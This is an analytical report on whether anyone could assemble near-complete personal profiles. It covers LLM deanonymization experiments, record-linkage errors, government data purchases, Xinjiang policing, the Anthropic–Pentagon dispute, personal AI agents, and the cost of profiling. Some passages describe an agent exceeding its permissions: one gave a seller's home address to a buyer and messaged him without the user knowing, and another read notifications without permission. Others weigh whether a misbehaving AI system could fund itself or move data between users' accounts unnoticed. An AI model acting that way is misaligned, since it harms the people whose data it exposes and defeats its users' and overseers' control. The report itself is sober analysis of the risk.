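Identification methods differ greatly in how accurate they remain as the number of candidates grows. Recognising authors by their writing style works among a handful of people but becomes unreliable beyond 100 to 1,000. Recognising phones by who contacts whom has the same weakness. Face recognition remains accurate among far more people. The law predicts that a system Google developed in the 2010s would pick the right person from a single photograph 62 per cent of the time among all 7.5 billion people then alive. For simple browser fingerprints, which combine details such as screen size and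 installed fonts, it predicts 75 per cent accuracy among 4 billion devices.

The researchers checked the law against 476 curves showing how correctness falls as a group grows, and it fitted them well. They computed most of the curves from public and artificial datasets, and took those for machine-learning methods from published experiments. For groups ten times larger than the one tested, the law's typical error was about 5 percentage points for exact matching and 10 for machine-learning methods. For groups a thousand times larger, the error for machine-learning methods rose to 23 points. The face data covered only a million people, so the 62 per cent figure is extrapolated to a group more than seven thousand times larger and could be badly wrong. The contrast between faces and writing style is more reliable than either number.

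### What language models add

Language models make a modest difference when the data are already in a table. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with AI agents. They drew 1,000 users at random, took a few ratings from each, slightly altered the star ratings and dates, and asked an agent which of the 1,000 users they came from. With only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 79.2 per cent of the time. The older statistical method managed 56.0 per cent, or 60.2 per cent when the researchers set it to tolerate larger errors in the dates. Claude 4.5 did worse than the older method, at 53.3 per cent, and its results varied a lot between samples. With eight ratings, both models and the older method scored at least 97 per cent.

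So GPT-5's advantage was large only where there was very little data. But Ko and colleagues gave the agents general instructions in plain language and built no custom program, whereas the older method needs someone to design a scoring rule for each new kind of data.

Language models can match free text to the right person, where older methods fail. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the people behind accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They chose 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an agent with web access a description drawn from each user's posts. The agent correctly named 226 users (67 per cent), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no name for the rest, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct.

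They then reversed the search, looking for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A language model summarised what each account revealed, a search program shortlisted similar ones, and further models chose the best candidate and estimated how likely it was to be right. The system could also return no match. The table gives recall at 99 per cent precision.

| Task | Possible accounts | Language models | Adapted Netflix method |
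|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Same user in different Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Same Reddit user before and after a year's gap | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |

A separate test in the same paper, with the same number of accounts and the same precision, found 33.0 per cent of the Hacker News users, so 45.1 per cent is the more favourable of two results. The film result is poor because most users mentioned few of the same films in both places. For nearly half, only one film appeared in both. At 90 per cent precision, the system found 3.1 per cent of users with one shared film and 48.1 per cent of those with ten or more. People who write a lot are much easier to find than people who write a little, which seriously limits any attempt to profile a whole country.

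Lermen and colleagues also estimated how recall would change with more accounts to search. At 90 per cent precision, it fell from 68.3 per cent with 1,000 accounts to 55.2 per cent with 89,000. If the decline continues along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, recall reaches 45 per cent at a million accounts and about 27 per cent at 100 million, a pool more than a thousand times larger than any they tested. Rocher and colleagues' 2025 paper lists this kind of straight-line projection among the shortcuts that led to large errors in either direction. Twenty-seven per cent is a reasonable guess at the method's recall in a population the size of a large country, but the experiment does not establish it.

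### How typical the test subjects are

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to LinkedIn from their Hacker News profiles probably reveal more about themselves than the average user, so the study's recall figures may be too high. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better to other users, because a careful system should decline to answer when a profile contains little information.

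Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated a fictional interview with each of 822 people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to public pages. The interviews were based on those pages but left out direct identifiers. The five best AI models identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people. Wen and Li also ran a search on 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. There may be more correct matches, because nobody outside Anthropic knows who the participants were, but the difficulty of verification probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Most people have less about them on the web than someone who has hosted a public question-and-answer session.

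Some of the success may also come from what the models memorised in training. Three of the models still identified 15 to 28 per cent of the 822 without any web search, presumably because these people appeared in their training data. Lermen and colleagues think most training sets also include Hacker News and Reddit posts. A collector can use memorised information like any other source, but a model will not have memorised much about a private person.

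Removing names from text does little to protect people whom models can already identify. When Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that the models had identified, at least one model still identified 85.3 per cent of them. Telling a model to respect privacy helped more, but in 37 per cent of the cases where it then withheld a name, it had already come across that name in its search. A collector would not give that instruction. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block this work, because each step looks like ordinary summarising and searching.

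Results for search histories also depend on which histories are selected. Ko and colleagues picked 40 histories from the AOL release that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and an agent with web access found ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm. Because the researchers chose promising cases, the one-in-four rate can't be used to estimate how many of the other 650,000 users could be identified.

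### When the person may not be in the file

In most of these tests, every person searched for has a matching record. Every LinkedIn profile in the experiment had a matching Hacker News account, but a collector who searches the site for every American will mostly be looking for people who have never used it. Hacker News has about 89,000 active accounts and the US has about 340 million people, so at most one American in 3,800 could have an active account.

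Lermen and colleagues examine this problem with Reddit users, 5,000 of whom had a second profile in the file and 5,000 of whom did not. Let π be the share of people searched for who are really in the file. Among those, *T* is the share the system matches correctly and *W* the share it matches to the wrong account. *F* is the share of people who aren't in the file but for whom the system names somebody anyway. Then

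precision = π*T* ÷ (π*T* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)

As π shrinks, the last term dominates, so even a tiny *F* ruins the result. Yet Lermen and colleagues report that their system kept at least 9 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision even if only one person in 10,000 was in the file.

A numerical example makes that result look much less secure. Suppose a collector searches for a million people, of whom 100 are in the file. A recall of 9 per cent gives nine correct matches, so 90 per cent precision allows only one false match among the other 999,900 people. An experiment with 5,000 people who are not in the file is too small to measure an error rate of one in a million, even if it finds no errors. If the true rate were one in 5,000, an experiment of this size would find no errors more than a third of the time, but the collector's million searches would produce about 200 false matches alongside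 the nine correct ones, a precision of about 4 per cent.

An investigator with a single target can manage this problem by checking the proposed account for contradictions. A collector profiling a whole country should search a dataset only for people who are likely to be in it. Card transactions and phone movements suit this better than any discussion site because they cover much of the adult population.

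### How errors accumulate

A profile with ten data classes needs at least ten links, one for each class. If each link has the same probability *p* of being correct, and errors are independent, the share of profiles with no wrong links is *p*¹⁰.

| Each link correct | Profiles with no wrong link | Flawed profiles in a group of 100,000 | Flawed profiles in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | About 10,000 | About 33 million |
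| 95% | 60% | About 40,000 | About 136 million |
| 90% | 35% | About 65,000 | About 221 million |

Many of these experiments report 90 per cent precision, at which two in three profiles would contain a stranger's data. To keep 99 per cent of profiles free of these errors, 99.9 per cent of links would have to be correct. Linking errors also add to the mistakes already in brokers' files, which even correct links would carry into the profiles.

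In practice, bad links would cluster on the same people, like other errors in a profile. There would therefore be somewhat fewer flawed profiles than the table suggests, but each would contain more bad links.

Errors also spread further when a collector joins files in a chain than when each file links directly to one reliable identity record. With direct links, a wrong match affects only one class of data. In a chain that runs from name to email address to phone number to movements, linking the email address to the wrong phone number also brings in all the movements of that number's owner. A false link can also merge two people into one profile, and the collector will then add any file that matches either of them.

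Demanding more certainty before linking records reduces false links but increases missed ones, which also accumulate. A collector who only buys data, and so already lacks communications, would have to re-identify people in four datasets: movements, prescriptions, card transactions and web visits. If each attempt succeeded for 42 per cent of people, as the Swiss experiment did with movements, and the successes were independent, all four would succeed for only 0.42⁴ ≈ 3 per cent. At 90 per cent each, the figure would be 66 per cent. With 42 per cent success in each dataset, the real share would probably be higher than 3 per cent, but only because the same well-documented people would be easy to find in all four.

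### Filling the gaps by guessing

A collector might ask a language model to fill gaps in a profile, a technique called attribute inference. Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that models could infer personal attributes such as location, income and sex from people's online comments. According to Thees and colleagues, the best model was correct on its first guess 85 per cent of the time and worked about 240 times faster than human investigators. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2025 system called AutoProfiler, in which four agents work together on a person's posts, with a reported accuracy of 85 to 92 per cent.

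These figures are averages over attributes that people tend to reveal, and for which a model can often guess the most common answer. Rare facts are much harder to infer. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a certain illness, and a model correctly flags 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it would flag 900 correctly and 9,900 wrongly, so only about one flagged person in twelve would have the illness.

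Many entries in a near-complete profile are also too specific to guess. A model may infer from someone's posts that they earn a good salary and take heart medicine, but it can't work out their account balance, the name of the medicine or who they phoned last Tuesday. Inference is least reliable for people who differ from others like them, and theirs are the records that would tell a collector the most. Wrong guesses are also little use for blackmail, since a person can't be threatened with the exposure of an affair that never happened.

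Guesses are more useful as leads. Lermen and colleagues' agent worked from inferred facts as well as stated ones, and a collector who guesses that somebody is a nurse in Ohio knows which licence register to search. If the register contains a matching person, the collector can replace the guess with a record. But using the same clue twice can make an error look like a confirmed fact. Suppose a collector wrongly attaches a phone to a woman because it spends its days near a hospital, infers from the phone's location that she is a nurse, and then treats her occupation as confirmation that the phone is hers. The profile now looks more consistent, but both the phone and the occupation are wrong.

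## How close organisations with lawful access have come

Unlike a concealed collector, a government can buy data openly, order companies to hand over records and keep large staffs on the work for years. If governments haven't managed to build near-complete profiles of their populations, a collector working through a shell company will probably struggle too. But laws and courts restrain governments, and a thief would ignore them, so a government's failure is evidence against the scenario only when the cause was technical.

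### What American intelligence agencies buy

The fullest official account is a report by a panel of advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 US intelligence agencies. The panel finished the report, ODNI (2022), in January 2022. ODNI released a partly declassified version in June 2023, after pressure from Senator Ron Wyden and a records request from the privacy group EPIC, according to Baumohl (2023), *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*. The report covers data that the public can buy, but not stolen data or products that companies sell only to governments.

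The panel wrote that commercial data now include sensitive information on nearly everyone, of a kind that agencies could once have obtained, if at all, only by targeting a particular person. Its main example is location. Since the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United States*, police have generally needed a warrant to get a person's long-term location records from a phone company, yet the same type of information on millions of Americans is openly for sale. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said in an interview quoted by The Record that the agency would keep some of this material in a safe if it had gathered it by traditional methods.

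The panel acknowledged that it knew little about how much data the agencies had bought. An attempt in early 2021 to find out what they had bought did not produce complete or reliable answers, so the panel worked from samples. It concluded that the agencies did not have a clear enough view of their own purchases. Agencies that cannot list their datasets have presumably not joined them all into one profile per person, although a single agency might have gone much further than the rest.

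The unclassified contracts in the report are more modest than some accounts suggest. McKenna, for example, in *US agencies buy vast quantities of personal information on the open market*, names seven agencies and departments that have purchased "vast amounts" of citizens' personal information. But the contracts include deals that agencies had only considered, and some are for reference works such as Banker's Almanac and those of Jane's, a military publisher. The panel did not measure how complete or accurate the data were. It quoted sellers' claims, such as LexisNexis's figure of 84 billion records from more than 10,000 sources.

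The Defense Intelligence Agency paid another agency to buy location data from smartphones around the world. It moved the American data into a separate database. The agency already had the data, but an internal rule let staff search it only with approval from lawyers and senior leaders. They had received that approval five times in two and a half years.

The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office used CLEAR, a commercial look-up service, to identify people. It told the panel that intelligence collection alone was often not enough for this, and that comparing commercial records with its own reduced the risk of confusing one person with another. So even an office with access to classified sources needed outside help to link records about people it was already investigating.

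Some of this buying may be covert. The panel notes that an agency could ask a seller to remove Americans' data before delivery, but US intelligence is very likely the only customer that would want this, so the request could reveal the buyer. This suggests that an organisation with professional cover could conceal its purchases. The panel also repeats Sherman's 2021 warning that foreign spies could buy data through front companies or steal them from a broker, but says it has not necessarily validated such examples.

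In a later statement on how agencies should handle such data, ODNI (2024) warned that seemingly harmless data can raise serious privacy concerns once someone combines them and analyses them with better tools. A year later, The Intercept reported that ODNI was planning a single web portal through which the agencies could buy commercial data. Such a portal would make it easier to know what data each agency has.

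In March 2026 the FBI told the Senate that it still buys location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). TechRadar's *US military troops can still be hit by targeted attacks* reports that the military service branches have switched off advertising tracking on government devices to keep their own people's data off the market. Location data from military sites remain on sale, possibly because troops and contractors also carry personal phones. To find out why, two members of Congress have asked the Pentagon's inspector general to examine data that agencies have already bought. In November, Sherman's *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (2026) still called on Congress to make federal law enforcement disclose what it buys.

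### Joining government databases since 2025

Government files contain much of what brokers lack, including official ID numbers, tax returns and medical claims. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to share unclassified records with one another, and critics feared this would create a master file on every American. The projects that reached the courts were narrower, each passing records from one body to another, often to check people's immigration status.

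| Data | From and to | What officials obtained or checked | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses in tax files | Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | About 47,000 people, of 1.28 million ICE had asked about | A judge had halted it |
| Social Security records | Social Security Administration to SAVE, a tool for checking citizenship and immigration status | Almost 50 million voter registrations | In use |
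| Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes | Health department to ICE | Contact and biographical details | A judge had allowed these, but barred health records from the states that sued |
| Food-aid records | States to the Department of Agriculture | Records from roughly half the states | A judge had protected 21 states that refused |

The tax case is the most informative about record linkage. The IRS found a match for fewer than 4 per cent of the people ICE asked about. Many of the others may never have filed a tax return, so the low match rate was not purely a failure of matching. The law requires such a request to include the person's address, which also helps the IRS find the right taxpayer. In February 2026 a federal judge found that the IRS had broken the confidentiality law more than 40,000 times, largely by giving ICE addresses when ICE had not supplied proper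 ones.

SAVE worked on a much larger scale, but it checked only whether each person was a citizen. Officials used it to check almost 50 million registrations and referred about 10,000 of them, or 0.02 per cent, for investigation as possible non-citizens. Some of those people were citizens. In Travis County, Texas, officials found that about a quarter of the 97 voters the tool had flagged had already shown proof of citizenship. One cause is that Social Security records often still list people as foreign after they have become citizens. A data collector could likewise match a person to the right record and still get a false result because the record is outdated.

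A lower court blocked staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then associated with Elon Musk, from the Social Security Administration's records, but the Supreme Court lifted that block in June 2025. In August the agency's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that DOGE staff had copied the agency's master file on more than 300 million people to a cloud server without proper security oversight. The file includes names, birth details, parents' names and Social Security numbers. The agency replied that it knew of no compromise of the data.

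In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted in a court filing that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server the agency had not approved, and that the agency could not determine exactly what they had shared. The complaint and the filing support the claim that insiders can move records on a whole country with little oversight, but they do not show that anyone joined those records to other files.

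If an American government ignored every legal barrier and joined all its files, it could probably meet the minimum for identity, family and work for most adults, and for health for the more than 100 million people whose care it pays for. It would also have current addresses for most people. Tax files show income and some accounts and debts, but they arrive once a year, and a near-complete profile requires financial data from the past three months. The government would mostly depend on commercial data without names for movements, purchases and browsing. It normally reads private messages by obtaining a court order for particular accounts. The combined file would be very intrusive but still fall well short of nine classes out of ten.

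### The police platform in Xinjiang

China's government faces far weaker legal limits, so it is a better test of the technical problem. The best-documented case is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang, a western region of about 25 million people. For its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials use with the platform and examined the app's code with a security firm.

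The platform tracked people's phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitored electricity and fuel use. It applied fairly simple rules to this data. If someone used a phone registered to another person, or a household used an unusually large amount of electricity, the app sent an official to find out why. Officials also entered details by hand, including height, blood type, car colour and religious practice.

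These forms show what the platform could not collect automatically. It could detect that a family was using more power, but somebody had to visit to find out why. An AI agent could take over the desk work and perhaps some of the phone calls, but it could not look around the house, and a secret collector could hardly send someone to every door.

Elsewhere in China, officials had made much less progress in joining records. Paul Mozur reported in *The New York Times* in 2018 that the country's surveillance was still a patchwork, with many police files not yet digital and others in mismatched spreadsheets that officials could not easily reconcile. The systems have probably improved since. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered data on a billion residents that had apparently leaked from the Shanghai police. Journalists confirmed some of the entries by phoning the people named in them. The sample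 held identity details, addresses, phone numbers and police reports, so the data covered few of the ten classes, though for a huge number of people.

The Xinjiang authorities acted on their data despite its gaps. According to a bulletin leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the detention camps. A state that can detain people on suspicion needs only a list of suspects, which would not be enough for a blackmailer, who has to know something true about the victim.

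### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) disagreed about what AI should do with data the government is already allowed to obtain. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A senior official told Axios that both categories had considerable grey areas, and that it was unworkable for the Pentagon to negotiate individual uses with a supplier (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

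In his statement of 26 February, Amodei warned that AI could assemble scattered data into a picture of anyone's life. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but objected that some domestic surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. He gave the government's purchases of data as an example.

The statement rejected a demand that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, had posted earlier that day. According to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*, Parnell wrote that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and was asking only to use the model "for all lawful purposes".

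Parnell's assurance may not cover Amodei's example. Listening to millions of phone calls without a warrant would be illegal, but the intelligence agencies treat commercial data as public information that they may buy. If analysing those data with AI does not count as surveillance, the Pentagon could do what Amodei described without breaking its promise to obey the law. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days and faced the same objection. In early March it announced contract language that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies.

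The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon produced strong claims about what AI can do but no test of them. David Bader, a computer scientist, told The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points used to be computationally impractical and has become trivial with AI. He may be right that AI makes the records easy to read and summarise. But faster analysis does not fill in diagnoses missing from the data or correct a broker's errors, and neither party has published figures on how accurate such profiles would be.

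The court cases have depended on procurement law. In March the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures that month and wrote that they appeared "designed to punish Anthropic", FedScoop reported. In August a district court found the designation unlawful under one of the laws. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In November the government opposed a rehearing by the full court, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse wrote that the court would probably grant one.

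The September ruling is relevant to whether an AI supplier could obstruct such profiling. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The court accepted that the department could reasonably worry about a model refusing to cooperate during operations. A supplier's restrictions can therefore obstruct a government, but the ruling allows the government to replace the supplier in response.

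### What people give to their assistants

If people hand over their data themselves, no one needs to buy or steal it. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that carries out everyday tasks for its user, and OpenAI has released similar agents called dots. These agents are more useful the more data they have about a user, so users connect them to their mail, calendars, messages and payment cards.

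Late that month Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*, Muse accepted a buyer's offer and gave him Robb's home address. Within a day the buyer arrived outside the house at night, and Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying that he was there. Robb knew nothing about this. He had given Muse an "always allow" permission for his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address, and had assumed it would check with him first.

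Robb had entered the address for buyers, and nobody broke into anything to get it. The incident is weak evidence about large-scale collection because it involved one fact about one user. But it shows that an agent can disclose personal data in an ordinary conversation when its user misunderstands what they have permitted it to do.

The amount of data an assistant can see matters more for the scenario than this mistake. An agent with full access to someone's accounts can read the content of their messages, which brokers do not sell and thieves have rarely obtained in bulk. End-to-end encryption does not protect messages that the user lets the agent read on their own device. Receipts show purchases, a bank connection shows balances, and a calendar may show medical appointments. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to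 a credit card takes in the whole transaction history almost at once, and that users cannot take back what it has already seen.

These data are also current, and they need much less record linkage because they come from accounts the user has connected. For a person who connects everything, an assistant could come closer to a near-complete profile than any broker, thief or government database described so far. If so, secret purchases and break-ins may be unnecessary, because the company that runs a popular assistant would already have the material, as would a misbehaving AI system that served as the assistant.

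This probably would not produce profiles of everyone. The data stay with the provider. Meta says that Muse keeps each user's information secure, and both companies run their agents on dedicated cloud computers. An outside collector would have to break in or extract facts from the agents one conversation at a time. A misbehaving assistant would have to move data between users' separate accounts without the company noticing. Many people will also connect only some of their accounts, or disconnect them later, as Robb largely did.

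Access is also getting harder in some places. In October Apple announced new controls on what agents can read on Macs, after a columnist reported that Muse had watched his notifications, including messages, without his permission. Meta says this kind of access is entirely opt-in.

The data cover only users and the people they deal with. Veronica Rivera, a professor at Georgia Tech, points out that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, although they never agreed to it. Suppose 5 per cent of people use one company's assistant, and a non-user has 20 regular contacts. If users are spread evenly, the chance that at least one of those contacts uses it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. On average, though, the assistant would see only 5 per cent of the non-user's one-to-one conversations. It would hold a few messages from most of the country, but hardly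 anything about non-users' finances, health or movements unless they had mentioned them to a user.

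## What it would cost, how complete it would be, and whether it would be noticed

Unlike a government, which can order companies to hand over records and take years to sort them, a concealed collector has to buy or steal the records and finish before they go out of date. Nobody seems to have published a budget for such a project, so the estimates here are original calculations based on published prices and stated assumptions.

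### Three budgets

Named records cost between $0.01 each, which brokers advertise for very large orders, and $0.32, the most the Duke University team paid. Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 on each agent search that tried to name the person behind an online profile. Suppose the collector buys one record in each of the ten data classes and runs one search per person:

cost = people × (10 × price per record + price per search)

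The national estimate covers only adults because brokers have so little data on children. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026) puts the population at 341.8 million in July 2025, including 72.0 million under 18. That leaves about 270 million adults.

| Item | One person | 100,000 people | 270 million adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten records each | $0.10–$3.20 | $10,000–$320,000 | $27 million–$864 million |
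| One search each | $1–$4 | $100,000–$400,000 | $270 million–$1.08 billion |
| Total | $1.10–$7.20 | $110,000–$720,000 | $297 million–$1.94 billion |

The bulk price applies only to very large orders, so the low figures in the first two columns are underestimates. A list broker might not sell a single name. If the smallest order were 5,000 records, about the size of most of the Duke purchases, ten lists would cost $6,000 to $16,000 at the prices the team paid. Someone with one target would do better to buy a people-search report for a few dollars.

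The table also uses marketing-list prices for every class of data. Brokers do not sell messages or named diagnoses, so a buyer spending these totals would get much less than a near-complete profile.

Assuming one search per person is also optimistic, because a collector who relied on purchases would have to re-identify people in four datasets. Four searches per person would cost $1.08 billion to $4.32 billion for the country and $400,000 to $1.6 million for the group. Some searches would also fail. Lermen and colleagues' agent succeeded two-thirds of the time, so each correct name cost about $1.50 to $6, and identifying ordinary people would probably cost more.

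These totals cover a single snapshot. The definition of a near-complete profile allows data to be at most a year old in three classes, three months old in another three and one month old in the remaining four. Staying within those limits takes 3 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 4 × 12 = 63 records per person per year. At the same prices, updating costs $170 million to $5.4 billion a year for the country, $63,000 to $2 million for the group, and at most about $20 for one person.

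The prices for records date from 2023, and inflation since then would add perhaps 10%. Search costs are more likely to have fallen, because the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped quickly for years. If they fell tenfold, one search per person nationwide would cost between $27 million and $108 million.

Even at today's prices, the searches are very cheap compared with human labour. Lermen and colleagues say their agents do in minutes what could take an investigator hours, and that language models threaten anonymity mainly by making it cheaper to identify people, rather than by surpassing human skill. At two hours per person, identifying every American adult would take 270,000 investigators a full year.

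A rich state or a large company could afford the national project, but an AI system that had to earn its own money probably couldn't. The lower national total is more than three times the $88 million that 14 North Koreans allegedly earned from about six years of fraudulent remote work, and almost 3,000 times the $100,000 that Andon Labs gave its shopkeeping agent. Profiling the group of 100,000 is much more affordable, since the upper total is about what a small business might spend in a year.

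### Storage and copying

Personal data take up much less space as text than as pictures. The table assumes 1,000 bytes for each class of text entries, a high estimate given that the stolen Mexican tax data took up roughly 770 bytes per record.

| Contents | Assumption | One person | 100,000 people | 270 million adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text entries in ten classes | 1,000 bytes per class | 10 kilobytes | 1 gigabyte | 2.7 terabytes |
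| A year of movements | A 20-byte entry every five minutes | 2.1 megabytes | 210 gigabytes | 570 terabytes |
| A year of messages | 50 a day, 200 bytes each | 3.7 megabytes | 365 gigabytes | 990 terabytes |
| A year of photographs | 1,000 at 2 megabytes each | 2 gigabytes | 200 terabytes | 540,000 terabytes |

The national text file would fit on one large hard disk. Cloud companies charge roughly $20 per terabyte per month, so storing every adult's text, movements and messages would cost about $31,000 a month, or less than $400,000 a year. The searches would cost at least $270 million. Adding photographs would raise the storage cost to around $130 million a year, but a near-complete profile doesn't require them.

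Copying the data over a connection of one gigabit per second would take six hours for the text file, nearly five months for the movements and messages, and 137 years for the photographs. A collector could use many connections at once and discard most of what it received. The minimum entry for location is the places where a person regularly stays, with times, so software can reduce a year of movements to a few lines by finding where the phone is at night and during the working day.

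Reading the messages would cost more than storing them. A year of one person's messages comes to about 900,000 tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for. For all adults, the total is about 250 trillion tokens, which would cost $25 million to $250 million to read at a cheap model's price of 10 cents to a dollar per million tokens.

Storage is a weak limit because anyone with money can rent more within minutes. More storage doesn't help a collector get messages that it can neither buy nor steal. The size of the data matters more during a theft, because the data must leave through the victim's network while staff may be watching. Thieves took 11 days to copy AT&T's call records.

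### How many profiles would be complete

Suppose each of the ten classes covers 80 per cent of adults. If the gaps are independent, 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, of adults have an entry in all ten. If the same people are missing from every class, the figure is 80 per cent. The definition allows one gap, which raises the figure for independent gaps to 38 per cent.

The evidence on missing records favours the second case. Brokers tend to lack data on the same people, such as the young and the poor. But the overlap isn't perfect. For example, a retired homeowner who pays in cash has a long address history but almost no purchases on file.

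A simple model with two groups gives a more realistic answer. It assumes that 70 per cent of adults are well documented, with a 95 per cent chance of an entry in each class, and that the other 30 per cent have a 45 per cent chance. The average chance is still 80 per cent.

| How the gaps fall | Entries in all ten classes | Entries in at least nine |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 11% | 38% |
| Mostly on the same people (two groups) | 42% | 64% |
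| Always on the same people | 80% | 80% |

The split between the groups is invented, so the middle row is only a guide. But it suggests that actual coverage is well above the 11 per cent.

Most volunteers in the Facebook audit who had a broker file found errors in it, so even people with few missing entries can have wrong ones. If each entry in the two-group model has an independent 90 per cent chance of being correct, the share of adults with near-complete profiles falls from 64 to 39 per cent. At 60 per cent, about the accuracy the median volunteer reported, it falls to 2 per cent. That last figure is probably too low for a collector who also has stolen government files, because the volunteers were rating marketing labels, and official records are more reliable.

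The 80 per cent assumption is generous. It requires a source of communications or health data that covers most of the country, and nobody outside the companies and agencies that hold such data is known to have one. If both classes are missing, no profile qualifies, however good the other eight classes are.

The collector would do better with a group of 100,000 employed professionals, because nearly all of them would be well documented. With the same 95 per cent coverage and 90 per cent accuracy, about 56,000 would have near-complete profiles. The collector wouldn't know which 56,000, since a wrong entry looks like a correct one. For a single target, errors matter less, and success depends mainly on whether the collector can get the person's messages or medical records.

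### How quickly the records go out of date

Address files go out of date more slowly than they did a decade ago because fewer Americans move, now about 11 or 12 per cent a year. Axios' *Fewer people are moving* (2025) reports roughly 11 per cent for 2024, the lowest in data going back to 1948, while *Household mobility reaches record low in 2024* (2025) gives 11.8 per cent, down from 15.4 per cent in 2010. Real Estate News' *Only about 1 in 10 households moved in 2024, study finds* (2026) counts households instead of people and reports 11.2 per cent, with little change in early data for 2025.

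Some people also move repeatedly, while others stay put for decades. If 12 per cent of people moved each year and everyone were equally likely to move, 47 per cent would have moved at least once after five years. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Overall Mover Rate Remains at an All-time Low* (2017) found that only 33.7 per cent had moved between 2010 and 2015, even though annual rates were higher then than now. Among people aged 25 to 29, the figure was 61.2 per cent. An old leak can therefore be a fairly good guide to a pensioner's current address but a poor guide to a young professional's.

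People change jobs more often than they move home. In January 2026, 20.6 per cent of wage and salary workers had been with their employer for a year or less, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure in 2026* (2026). The Bureau's figure for 2024 was 22.2 per cent, with another 7.3 per cent at 13 to 23 months, so a two-year-old list would have the wrong employer for about three in ten current workers, or no employer for those who had just started work. The figures don't show who has stopped working or been promoted by the same employer, and those people's listed jobs would also be wrong. Federal employees stay longer, with a median of 7.0 years compared with 3.9 in the private sector, so a file on a large ministry would stay accurate longer than most.

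Phone numbers cause a worse kind of error. The telecoms regulator, the FCC, explained in 2018 that people give up numbers when they change provider without keeping their number, or get a new landline after moving. A provider may hold a residential customer's old number for at most 90 days before making it available to someone else. After that, the number may belong to a stranger, and a collector who uses it to join files will add the stranger's records to the profile.

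After one year without updates, about 88 per cent of addresses and 79 per cent of employers would still be right. If moves and job changes were unrelated, both would be right for roughly 70 per cent of people. The real figure would be somewhat higher because people often move for a new job. Of entries at the three-month limit, about 3 per cent would have the wrong address and 5 per cent the wrong job. The U.S. Postal Service processes more than 93,000 address changes on an average day, according to its *Postal Facts*.

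### The chance that somebody reports the buyer

Suppose a collector deals with 50 sellers, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it to an authority, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

Both numbers are assumptions, and the answer is very sensitive to them.

| Chance that each seller reports | 10 sellers | 50 sellers | 500 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
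| 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

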